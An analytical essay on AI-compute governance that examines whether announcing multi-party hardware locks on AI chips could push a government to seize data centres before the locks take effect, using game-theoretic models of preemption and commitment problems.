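# Locks on AI Compute and the Risk of Early Seizure: When Delay Makes a Power Grab More Dangerous

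## How a safeguard that buys time can bring an attempt forward

A delay safeguard, or lock, is a technical or institutional barrier that makes an action take longer without making it impossible. The time lock on a bank vault is one example. Researchers in AI governance have proposed locks for compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run advanced AI. One purpose is to stop a government from quickly putting those chips to an illegitimate use, such as keeping a leader in office after a lost election. But a lock takes time to agree on and install, and the government it constrains will usually know in advance when it will take effect.

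A government might learn on 1 March that, from 1 September, its largest AI data centres will run only with the approval of five keyholders: its own digital ministry, two allied governments, the company that made the chips and a private auditor. A keyholder is a party whose cryptographic approval counts towards running the chips or changing their rules. The quorum, the number who must agree, is three. Until September, the president can give the data centres an order by having a minister telephone their operator, but after that the same order will need the consent of at least two outsiders. Most governments would object but comply. But a president who is already thinking about postponing a vote now has a deadline. The window, the period between when the government foresees the lock and when it takes effect, is six months.

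Chips matter to such a president because they might replace people whose cooperation he or she would otherwise need. A leader who takes or keeps power illegitimately depends on officers, police, censors, people to read intercepted messages, and people to run the ministries after the honest staff resign. Any of them can refuse. Capable AI systems could do part of their work, so control of the chips could substitute for some of their consent. No one knows how large a part, but the worry is familiar in writing on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that centralising AI in one organisation could, at worst, help an oppressive or illegitimate government to monopolise it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists abuse by authoritarian governments among the dangers of central control over access to chips. The chips are also easy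 to find, because the vast majority, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out. This concentration helps inspectors, but it would equally help a government that sent soldiers to seize the chips.

Multi-party control is meant to stop any one party from starting AI chips alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme in which chips begin a job only after all parties have signed it cryptographically. It compares this with permissive action links, the devices that keep a nuclear weapon locked until several authorised people act together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) would let a quorum of states set the rules that chips enforce, and the chips would stop if they missed a regular update, due perhaps every three months.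 *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions agreement among several parties as one use for security circuits inside the chip. Day-to-day control can rely on operating licences, which are signed, expiring permissions that a locked chip needs to keep working. Choosing the keyholders is harder than designing the cryptography. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that no single government, vendor or regulator should hold sole authority over enforcement. However, every extra keyholder with a veto also gains power over everybody else.

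There is a strong case for delay, because a seizure of power is most likely to succeed if it is over before its opponents can coordinate. Eight extra weeks let a court hear a case and rule on it. Officials who would be afraid to refuse an unlawful order alone can find out that colleagues also plan to refuse. Allies can threaten sanctions while there is still time to influence the outcome, and the public can learn what is happening and strike or march. Breaking the lock also gives early proof to people who would otherwise have waited for it, because a government will struggle to pass off cutting open chip enclosures as routine. A leader who foresees all this may never try. Even a breakable lock can have these effects, but its lead time (how long it takes to open, break or work around the lock once the attempt begins) must be longer than the time opponents need to organise.

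### Three responses to a lock that a government can see coming

That argument assumes that the government makes its attempt after the lock is in place and starts no earlier than it would have without one. The government could instead act before the lock is in place, or start sooner than it otherwise would have.

The simplest way this can happen is early seizure, which means taking control before a lock takes effect or tightens because waiting would make success less likely. In the example, the president would send loyal engineers into the data centres in August, when the operator can still run the chips alone, rather than the following spring, when running them would require three signatures. The president may not have decided anything in March, but the lock takes away the chance to decide later, and someone about to lose that chance may act while they still have it.

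A more patient government can build hidden capacity, meaning chips, facilities or forces outside the lock's reach. Barnett, whose subject is international limits on AI development rather than power grabs, thinks that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse to let anyone count the chips in sensitive military data centres. The hidden stock need not be large. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the main type of AI chip, but a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the top open models, the numbers that make up a trained system, come to about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive, and nobody has a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. So a government could spend its six months copying a model and hiding a modest number of chips, then accept the lock on 1 September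 without protest. It could not run the model on a national scale, but it might have enough capacity to monitor a general staff.

Governments with no bad intentions could also end up buying ungoverned chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, citing work by Heim from 2024, notes that a remote off-switch could deter even allies from using governed chips. If a cautious ministry stockpiled ungoverned chips for that reason, a less scrupulous successor would inherit them.

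A government can also start breaking the lock at the first sign of a crisis. Suppose breaking it takes eight weeks, and a confrontation with parliament or a neighbouring state could peak in four. A government that waits until it is sure it needs the chips will be too late, so it starts while the trouble may well pass. The keyholders see engineers opening enclosures and cannot tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for a coup. Their obvious response is to let the operating licence lapse, and a government that was only taking a precaution then has little to lose by continuing to break the lock.

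### Schelling's burglar, and the fear of moving second

Strategists call striking or seizing first preemptive when the other side seems about to act, and preventive when the motive is that one's own position is likely to worsen later. Early seizure during the window is preventive, since the keyholders threaten nothing in August and the president acts then because the president's position will be worse in September. Breaking the lock in a crisis is closer to preemption, since the government fears that the keyholders or a foreign enemy is about to act.

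The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the preemptive case in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American research institute RAND, and again in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on.

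In the simplest version of a game Schelling built, fear of this kind feeds on itself only when the underlying risk of attack is high enough. Each of two players gets 1 if neither attacks, 0 if both do, 0.5 for a surprise attack on a passive opponent and −0.5 for being that opponent, so peace is best for both. Schelling then supposes that each player may attack anyway, with a known probability P, through error or irrationality, or because everyone has misread what he wants. With P at 0.2 on both sides, a player whose opponent means to hold back gets 0.64 on average by holding back too and 0.4 by attacking, so both hold back. With P at 0.8, the figures are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. Players switch to attacking when P passes 1 − h, where h is the payoff from a successful surprise attack, so the threshold here is 0.5. Below the threshold, fears about the other side's fears don't make an attack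 any more likely, but above it both players are certain to attack.

Gradual escalation appears once people act out of nervousness or rely on warning systems that make mistakes. A more sensitive detector misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, which can lead one side to retaliate for an attack that never happened. The other side sees this added danger and makes its own detector more sensitive too. Keyholders watching data centres for tampering would be running this kind of warning system. So would a government watching the keyholders for signs that they will withhold the next licence, and it could mistake a clerical error that delays a renewal for a deliberate refusal.

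Schelling also supplies what may be the best theoretical argument for locks. If a surprise attack succeeds only with probability Q, the level of P at which peace breaks down becomes 1 − Qh. In the example, cutting Q from 1 to 0.5 raises that level from 50 to 75 per cent. Schelling compares the situation to two wary business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should pay for it, because they can do business only when both have one. Even forced postponement could help, provided the players used the time to reach a binding agreement.

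But in that picture the padlocks are already on the vault. During the six months before the lock takes effect, a surprise seizure is as likely to work as before, while the announcement gives the government a reason to hurry and everyone else a reason to suspect that it will. The game also fits a would-be autocrat badly in one respect, because someone who prefers seizing power to the status quo has an h above 1 and can have reason to attack without fearing the other side. Only a low Q deters such a person. If h is 1.5, Q must be below two thirds, even when the opponent is certain never to attack, and the lock does not lower Q until September.

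The condition Schelling sought is called crisis stability. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, calls a nuclear crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. For a lock, crisis stability means that neither the government nor the keyholders gain by moving first when tension rises. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to use an asset at once because it may soon be destroyed, disabled or taken away, undermines this stability. Chips that stop working at the end of the quarter create that pressure. Petrie and colleagues would make the update interval adjustable, so that the responsible parties could shorten it when necessary. Keyholders would be most inclined to do so during a crisis, when the government would have the most reason to use the chips before losing them.

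By Schelling's standard, measures against surprise attack should reduce the advantage of striking first, not only make attack harder. A lock that adds eight weeks of work but still leaves the chips with whoever starts first does not meet that standard. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that the worst confrontation is one where each side expects to win by being quick and to lose by being slow (passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation*, 2026).

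This reasoning applies only where someone is already considering a seizure, because otherwise a deadline has no attempt to bring forward. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1988 that countries do not mainly attack one another because they mistakenly believe the other is about to attack. Acton agrees that the main causes of conflict are political, but replies that nobody had claimed otherwise and that the concern is what happens once relations are already bad. Similarly, a licensing scheme does not make a contented constitutional government seize power.

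Acton also sorts a vulnerable-feeling state's reactions by how long they take: it can fire within minutes, raise alert levels in hours or days, redeploy weapons in months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and this appears to have helped prompt the decision to send missiles to Cuba. Building hidden capacity is also one of the slower reactions, and it may begin long before anyone would speak of a crisis.

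### Four meanings of "more dangerous"

The claim that a lock makes a power grab more dangerous can mean that an attempt becomes more likely, comes sooner, succeeds more often, or is more violent. A lock can improve one of these and worsen another. In a hypothetical case, announcing a lock raises the chance of an attempt from 10 to 15 per cent and cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 60 to 30 per cent. The chance of a successful seizure then falls from 6 to 4.5 per cent, even though an attempt is 50 per cent more likely.

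An earlier attempt is not always more dangerous. A plot rushed forward to August may be poorly prepared, with half the officers not yet recruited, and it would have weaker AI than a plot two years later. But it would also face courts and allies who had been counting on the lock and had made no other preparations.

Violence is the easiest of the four to overlook. A president who could seize unlocked compute with a telephone call may need someone to hold engineers at gunpoint or kidnap the auditor if there is a lock. Foreign governments could also use force. Petrie and colleagues note that the prospect of one state gaining a massive technological lead through AI could lead its rivals to take preemptive military action, and catching a state breaking its lock would give them reason to think the time to act had come. A lock might well make seizures rarer but more violent, and whether that is an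 improvement depends on how much rarer they become.

Nobody has yet put a large stock of AI chips under a multi-party lock, so there is no record of how a government behaves when such a lock is about to take effect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls these mechanisms highly speculative. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but list technical problems still to solve, and Barnett writes in 2026 that chip monitoring has not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations. The evidence has to come from the proposals, from models such as Schelling's, and from other cases in which people had limited time to act: general staffs, nuclear programmes, officers about to lose their posts, and investors who expected a fund to stop paying out. None of these cases closely matches a president with six months left. Coups, unlike runs on a fund,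 can provide evidence about bloodshed, so the cases also bear on different meanings of "dangerous".

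## When waiting becomes worse than acting: two worked calculations

The president with six months left could, in principle, make a deal with the opposition. A seizure would be risky for everybody because people might die and a president who failed would probably go to prison. Both sides should therefore prefer a settlement in which the president accepts the lock and the opposition promises a safe retirement if the president later loses office. But the opposition would have to keep that promise after 1 September, when the president could do little about a breach.

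### A promise that nobody can make binding

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, since both sides lose something in a war and some settlement would usually leave both better off. One reason is that two sides can fail to settle even when both want to, because one of them would later have reason to break the agreement. Suppose a strong state has a rival that is growing. The rival does not want a war while it is weak, so it will offer a great deal now. But no authority above the two states can make it keep its word once it is stronger. The declining state may then prefer to fight while its odds are good.

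*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models two states disputing a territory, where fighting would destroy a fraction d of its value. The rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it prefers to fight now whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. So if war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make it fight. Even if the rising state gave up the whole territory for one round, it would not prevent the war, because one good round is worth little to the declining state compared with worse terms in every later round.

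The two states in this model agree about who is stronger, understand each other's motives and both want to avoid the costs of war. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. This fear fits the president's situation better than the one in Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar. The president has enough reason to act if a future government might prosecute and the president would by then have lost one means of resisting it.

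The same reasoning covers struggles inside a state. Powell finds the mechanism in existing models of coups, long civil wars and politicians' attempts to put a policy beyond their rivals' reach. In each, the parties divide a stream of benefits, cannot commit themselves to future shares, and can use force to secure a share at the price of destroying part of the stream. Write B for the total value of the stream, M₁ and M₂ for what each party could secure by force, and δ for the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. Fighting follows if party 1 is the one gaining strength and

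δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − (M₁(now) + M₂(now)).

The left side is the shift in power over one period. The right side is the surplus the parties save by not fighting, which they can offer each other to avoid a fight. Because the shift is measured per period, its speed matters as well as its size. This is an argument for tightening a lock in stages, but only if the other side offers the leader something at each stage.

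Powell also models a ruling faction that can take its country to war. The faction may fight even when the country as a whole would do better to settle, but only if fighting improves the faction's chance of staying in office. The temptation is stronger when the faction in power must leave a smaller share to the other faction.

Fearon's remedy is for the rising side to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, as great powers once did when they compensated each other for territorial gains. An opposition that stands to gain from a lock could try something similar, such as letting the president's party appoint one of the five keyholders. How much it would have to give up depends on how much power the lock would shift, which nobody knows. The size of the shift is also uncertain in arguments about war between states over AI. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*,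 applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence and estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which no one could hold that country to its earlier promises. A reader who had looked into the same question put the chance below 10 per cent. If that is right, rivals would have much less reason to attack beforehand.

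### Why a first-move advantage need not produce an attack

Peace can hold even when attacking first brings an advantage, if war is costly enough. Fearon illustrates the danger of such an advantage with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone, and the prospect of future dealings does not help, because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead. For states, Fearon shows that no self-enforcing peace exists if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. If a state wins 60 per cent of the time when it attacks and 40 per cent when it is attacked, peace can hold as long as those costs exceed 20 per cent of what is at stake.

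Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power, since a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. But this advantage often doesn't matter, because it is too small or the consequences of war are too terrible. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) modeled nuclear crises as games in which even a successful first strike leaves the attacker open to devastating retaliation. Striking first could then be the least bad choice only for a state that thought war sufficiently likely. Powell identified four general conditions under which these games are completely stable despite first-strike advantages, and concluded that the usual reasoning about crisis stability focuses too narrowly on those advantages.

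*Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) extends the result to more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, a crisis is completely stable if a first strike makes sense for each power only when it puts the probability of war above (M − 1)/M. This threshold is 50 per cent for two powers and 80 per cent for five. The intuition for two powers is that only one can strike first, so they cannot both be right to think that the other probably will.

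This directly challenges Schelling, and Fearon largely agrees with Powell. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states that both want peace, and would attack only out of fear of each other, could not resolve this by talking. In Fearon's reading, even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason that the advantage of going first made war inevitable. Large first-strike advantages more plausibly make other disputes harder to settle than cause war by themselves. A government and its keyholders could therefore tolerate a lock that slightly favours whoever moves first. Early seizure is harder to rule out, because it does not require a second player who might strike.

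### The window

The following numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured what a president would risk to stay in power. A successful seizure is worth 100 to the leader, a failed one −60, secure office 30, and losing office 0. An attempt today has a 50 per cent chance of success, so its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. That is less than the 30 from secure office, so a leader who felt safe would not try.

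But with probability p, someone will later try to remove the leader, who must then either leave quietly or attempt a seizure. Without a lock, the later attempt would also be worth 20, which is better than leaving. Waiting is therefore worth 30(1 − p) + 20p, or 30 − 10p, which is above 20 for any p below 1. So the leader waits, and attempts a seizure only if someone tries to remove them.

Suppose that a lock is coming and will cut the chance of a later success to 30 per cent. A later attempt would be worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so a threatened leader would do better to leave. Waiting is therefore worth 30(1 − p), which is less than the 20 from acting now if p is above one third. In that case the leader acts before the lock takes effect, and otherwise waits and never makes an attempt.

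| Chance of facing removal later (p) | Value of waiting, no lock | Value of waiting, lock coming | Chance of a successful seizure, no lock | Chance of a successful seizure, lock coming | Chance of a successful seizure, lock already in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 27 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 24 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 26 | 18 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 24 | 12 | 30% | 50% | 0% |
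| 0.8 | 22 | 6 | 40% | 50% | 0% |

At p = 0.4, the announcement raises the chance of a successful seizure from 20 to 50 per cent. All of that harm comes from the delay before the lock takes effect, since the same lock already in force would have reduced the chance to zero. The increase is greatest for leaders just above the threshold, because a moderately worried leader might otherwise have got through the whole term without being tested. A leader with a p of 0.8 would quite likely have tried anyway, so the announcement adds only 10 points.

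Whether announcing locks does harm overall depends on how many leaders are in that position. Suppose there are ten governments, nine with a p of 0.1 and one with a p of 0.4. The expected number of successful seizures is 0.65 without locks and 0.5 with locks announced in advance. If two of the ten have a p of 0.4, announcing locks raises the expected number from 0.8 to 1. So the policy could lower the risk in nearly every country that adopted it and still cause more seizures than it prevented.

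### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that leaders respond to the odds. There is some evidence that coup plotters do. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup. The calculation also assumes that this leader values secure office at only 30 and a successful seizure at 100, which would make the leader unusually ambitious. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counts 147 self-coups (rapid moves by sitting leaders against their own governments) between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year worldwide.

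If a leader is ambitious enough, whether they act or wait depends on four further assumptions. The table shows how much each would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the leader to wait.

| Assumption | Starting value | Leader waits at p = 0.4 if it is | Leader waits at p = 0.8 if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of life after losing office | 0 | above 5 | above 17.5 |
| Leader's confidence that the lock will arrive on time | 100% | below 75% | below 12.5% |
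| Cost of a failed attempt | 60 | above 64 | above 88 |
| Chance that opponents discover and stop the attempt | 0% | above 2.5% | above 17.5% |

At p = 0.4, acting early is worth 20 and waiting is worth 18, so a small improvement in the leader's prospects from waiting, or a small added risk from acting, would reverse the choice. At p = 0.8, reversing it would take a much larger change.

Fear of losing office matters most, because the lock changes nothing when p is zero. Helmke, in *Institutions on the Edge*, uses bargaining theories of war to explain crises between presidents, legislatures and courts in Latin America. *Could Trump set off a constitutional crisis?* (Good Authority, 2017), a short account of that research, gives figures for 474 administration-years in 18 countries between 1985 and 2008. Under divided government, legislatures tried to force out about one president in 20, and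 one in five of those with strong constitutional powers. Both rates are below one third, but they leave out election defeats and military coups, and a president who has just lost the support of their own party will put the danger much higher than the average. Helmke finds that strong presidents are more likely to attack the legislature and the courts preemptively after losing that support. Alberto Fujimori, who closed Peru's congress, said, "If I hadn't taken those measures, they would have deposed me."

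A high p is not enough to make early seizure worthwhile. Democratic leaders facing a close election may have an even chance of losing office, yet hardly any respond with a coup. One reason is that losing is bearable, since they can write memoirs, join company boards and stand again. In the calculation, raising the value of losing office from 0 to 10 moves the threshold for p from one third to one half, and raising it to 20 removes the incentive for early seizure. An amnesty might achieve this, but only if the leader believes the next government will honour it, which brings back the commitment problem.

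Helmke, Jeong and Kim (2022), in *Insecure Institutions*, argue from data on 18 Latin American countries that greater insecurity leads presidents to gut judicial independence, because courts can help decide whether they survive in office. This happens even though a president who may soon be in opposition has reason to want courts that can constrain the next one. An insecure leader has the same reason to welcome the lock, but if keyholders had similar influence over the leader's survival, they could expect similar treatment.

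The result also depends heavily on how firmly the leader expects the lock. If the leader thinks it will arrive on time with probability f, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 2f), which is one half when f is 50 per cent. A lock that everybody expects to be late is therefore less provoking than one with a firm date, at least until installation begins. Chips that already contain a working lock when they reach the data centre leave no window for acting before the lock takes effect, although the older chips next to them still do.

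A heavier penalty for failure weakens the incentive to act early, and a penalty of 100 removes it at any p below 1. If the penalty is lowered to 40, an attempt before the lock is worth as much as secure office, so any risk of removal is enough to make the leader act early. An attempt against the lock is also then worth 2 instead of −12, so the lock no longer deters a threatened leader even once it is in force.

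Relative to its size, a change in the chance of detection has the largest effect. If opponents have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the preparations in time to stop them, the value of an early attempt falls from 20 to 12, and only leaders with a p above 0.6 go ahead. At 25 per cent, the attempt is worth nothing. Monitoring the data centres before the lock takes effect may therefore do more good than strengthening the lock.

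Detection is likely to be weakest for hidden capacity. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that shift the balance of power by investing in weapons. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the investment may go unseen, a state may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished programme. Rivals know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. A government that could be hiding chips might therefore provoke a reaction even if it had hidden none. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the model's key innovation is the delay between investing in a capability and being able to use it, because this delay gives the other side time to act. Secretly built data centres would involve such a delay too.

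### The lead time

Once a lock is in force, the leader's calculation changes. Even a legitimate government may worry about needing its chips quickly. Suppose tension has risen and officials put the chance of an emergency at 2 per cent a day. The chance of at least one emergency within n days is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2 per cent for one day, about 25 per cent for 14 days and about 45 per cent for 30.

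Suppose that starting to break the lock does 20 units of harm, counting money, suspicion and strained relations with the keyholders, and that an emergency that catches the government unready does 100. A cautious planner might start work if the chance of an emergency before the lock could be open is above 20 per cent. If the chance of an emergency is 2 per cent a day, any lock that takes 12 days or more to break exceeds that threshold.

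| Time needed to break the lock | Chance of an emergency in that time, at 2% a day | Daily risk above which the planner starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 20% |
| 14 days | 25% | 1.6% |
| 30 days | 45% | 0.7% |
| 56 days | 68% | 0.4% |

The planner therefore starts earlier when the lock is longer. With a one-day lock, the planner waits until the danger is acute, but with an eight-week lock, the planner starts when the daily risk reaches 0.4 per cent, or roughly an 11 per cent chance of an emergency in a month. General staffs faced comparable pressure to start early in July 1914 because their mobilisation timetables were slow.

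One flaw in the planner's rule is that it counts a government as ready once it has started breaking the lock. If the emergency comes on day three, a 14-day job has barely begun. Suppose instead that a half-broken lock is useless and that the tension will pass after 60 days. Starting today then helps only if the emergency comes after the lock is open and before day 60. The chance of that is 46 per cent for a 14-day lock, 25 per cent for a 30-day lock and under 3 per cent for an eight-week lock. The government would start on the 14-day or 30-day lock but not the eight-week one. If the lock took only a day to break, the government could wait for the emergency and lose only that day.

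On these assumptions, locks that take a moderate time to break create the most pressure to start breaking them during a crisis. If a lock takes longer to break than most crises last, a government has little reason to start during one. But a nervous government then has more reason to prepare in quiet times, by breaking the lock in advance or building hidden capacity.

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a nuclear power would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and was struck. They judged the American and Soviet forces of the day not unduly unstable, but warned that merely reducing the number of weapons could make matters worse, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than the total. Locking a larger share of a country's chips could backfire in a similar way if it made being caught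 unready more harmful.

Keyholders can influence both costs. If they are sure to notice tampering and respond to it, starting might cost 50 instead of 20. At 2 per cent a day, a planner following the rule would then start only on locks that take 35 days or more to break. As before, though, the keyholders risk bringing on the emergency themselves if they refuse the next licence. They could also lower the cost of being unready by promising to decide on any genuine emergency request within a day. If that cut the cost from 100 to 25, with starting back at 20, the planner would start only on locks that take 80 days or more. A president planning a seizure could invent an emergency to exploit this promise, so the keyholders would need a way to check the facts within hours.

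## Proposals for multi-party locks on AI chips

What the chips do when nobody signs determines how quickly keyholders could grant an emergency request and how much a government would lose by defying them. Researchers have published two fairly detailed designs, mainly with treaties between states and stolen chips in mind rather than leaders who refuse to leave office. But in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that if a country's military came to consist largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country. They think guarantees built into the hardware could help keep armed forces under democratic, civilian command.

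### Rules that expire and licences that run out

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, this guarantee processor has access to everything that goes in and out. It can sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else. It can also enforce rules, such as blocking a very large training run that lacks approval. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and the manufacturer could also set it to disable the chip permanently.

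The rules are part of the firmware, the built-in software that controls the device, and every version of it expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about one month at first, so that engineers can correct faults quickly, and perhaps three months once the system is stable. In their basic arrangement, every keyholder must sign a change to the rules, but a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the existing ones. Otherwise a single keyholder could make demands on the others by refusing to sign. Under a majority rule, two keyholders out of three could still make demands on the third.

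Operating licences raise a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie mention licences that any one of several states could sign, so that chips would stop only if all of them refused. That version would not stop the president with six months left, because the government's own digital ministry could always sign. If all five keyholders had to sign, the private auditor alone could shut down the country's largest data centres. The quorum of three lies between these extremes, and much of the argument over any real lock would probably be about the size of the quorum.

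The other design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, does less but builds the lock into the chip. Thousands of small circuits, spread across the chip, each control an operation that the chip needs. Each circuit keeps an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the operation stops working and the chip can no longer compute properly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken network connection before the chips stop.

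A government that seized chips would face different deadlines under the two designs. Firmware in a flexible guarantee expires by a clock inside the device, so the time runs down even while a captured data centre stands idle. The off-switch counts operations, so idle chips keep their allowance for as long as they have power. But the allowance returns to zero if the power fails, so the government could not move the chips to a military base without losing it, and its opponents could stop the chips by cutting off the electricity.

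Either lock would take much longer to introduce than the six months in the president's case. Petrie notes that chips take years to design and manufacture, and that new ones take even longer to replace the old. Aarne and Petrie accept that when restricted chips first appear, almost all of the world's compute will be unrestricted. They propose that an international body register fabrication plants, data centres and unlocked chips, while intelligence agencies look for illegal stockpiles. Because the replacement would be gradual, a leader would have no single deadline to act before, which should weaken the incentive for early seizure. But a patient government would also have years to hide old chips.

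### What a seized data centre is worth

Neither design paper works out how the length of a licence would affect a government considering a seizure, so the calculations here are inferences from how the chips would behave. If the keyholders stop signing as soon as they learn of a seizure, the chips keep running until the current licence expires. A government that captures 100,000 chips with 29 days left on the licence gets 100,000 × 24 × 29, or 69.6 million chip-hours. With a one-day licence, it gets at most 2.4 million.

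Shorter licences reduce what someone can gain by seizing the chips, but they require more renewals. At each renewal, a keyholder could demand something or a clerk could make a mistake. The last column of the table uses an assumed accidental failure rate of one renewal in a thousand.

| Length of licence | Most chip-hours a seizure can yield | Renewals a year | Chance of an accidental lapse within a year |
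|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.4 million | 365 | 31% |
| 7 days | 16.8 million | 52 | 5% |
| 30 days | 72 million | 12 | 1.2% |
| 90 days | 216 million | 4 | 0.4% |

If one copy of a capable model needs eight chips, 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies at once. With a month-long licence, a government could have these copies read intercepted messages and do the work of officials who had resigned, and it could perhaps outlast a general strike. A one-day licence would stop this after a day, but the first day may matter most, because officers and officials are then deciding whom to obey. A short licence is therefore better at stopping a government from using the chips to keep power than from using them to seize it.

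The expiry date gives the government a reason to seize the chips early whenever it doubts that the keyholders will renew. If a 30-day licence has 20 days left, seizing the chips today yields 20 days of use. Waiting until just after the renewal date yields 30 days if the keyholders renew and none if they don't. A government that cared only about chip-hours, and could seize the chips equally easily on either date, would wait only if it put the chance of renewal above two thirds. That threshold is 97 per cent with 29 days left and 17 per cent with five days left. Doubts about the next renewal are therefore most dangerous straight after the last one. Keyholders who intend to refuse have a reason to keep quiet until the licence has almost run out, and a government that knows this will find their silence less reassuring.

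With a one-day licence the percentages are the same, but a seizure would gain far less, so it is less likely to be worth the risks. But the government would depend on the keyholders every day of the year. If its hospitals or air defences ran on the chips, it would probably ask for a long emergency licence signed in advance, much as nuclear powers have sometimes authorised commanders to fire if they lose contact with their leaders. A seizure would then offer a large gain again, which the short licence was meant to prevent.

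Petrie and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which they call a baseline ruleset. When the licence or the firmware expires, the chips would still do certain work, such as running models that the keyholders had permanently approved. A refusal would then do less harm, and the government would have less reason to seize the chips pre-emptively. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. The baseline would also exempt small clusters. This may matter little for a treaty on training frontier models, but by Barnett's figures it could leave a government able to run one that has already been trained.

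### When an agreement between rivals holds

The keyholders may themselves be rivals. If two powers each accept a lock because the other does, both need a reason not to break it. Aarne and Petrie model this choice in an appendix. Each side gets 1 as long as both comply. If one breaks the agreement, the other follows as soon as it finds out, and a race begins. With probability P(doom), the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. If it doesn't, one side wins and gets U(W). The loser gets 0, and so does everyone in a catastrophe. P(W|D) is the chance that the side that broke the agreement first wins a race that avoids catastrophe. Complying is better than breaking the agreement if

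U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The agreement then holds as long as P(W|D) is below 0.74, so a state would need odds of roughly three to one in its favour before cheating made sense. They base the value for P(doom) partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The value for U(W) has less evidence behind it. They say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to how much it held would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, and they chose 1.5 as a compromise between that and a state with little interest in gaining more.

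That choice largely determines the result. If U(W) is 2, the limit on P(W|D) falls to 0.56. If U(W) is 10, the limit falls to 0.11, which no agreement could meet, because whoever starts a race first should have at least an even chance of winning. The ambitious leader in the earlier calculation has a U(W) of about 1.8, on a scale where failure is 0 and secure office is 1. If there were no risk of a catastrophe such as civil war, that leader would try to seize power whenever the chance of success was above 56 per cent.

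U(W) and P(doom) may also rise together. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have more reason to fight over it. The paper also lists loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy as risks. In the model, if U(W) doubled from 1.5 to 3 while P(doom) rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the limit on P(W|D) would fall only from 0.74 to 0.67.

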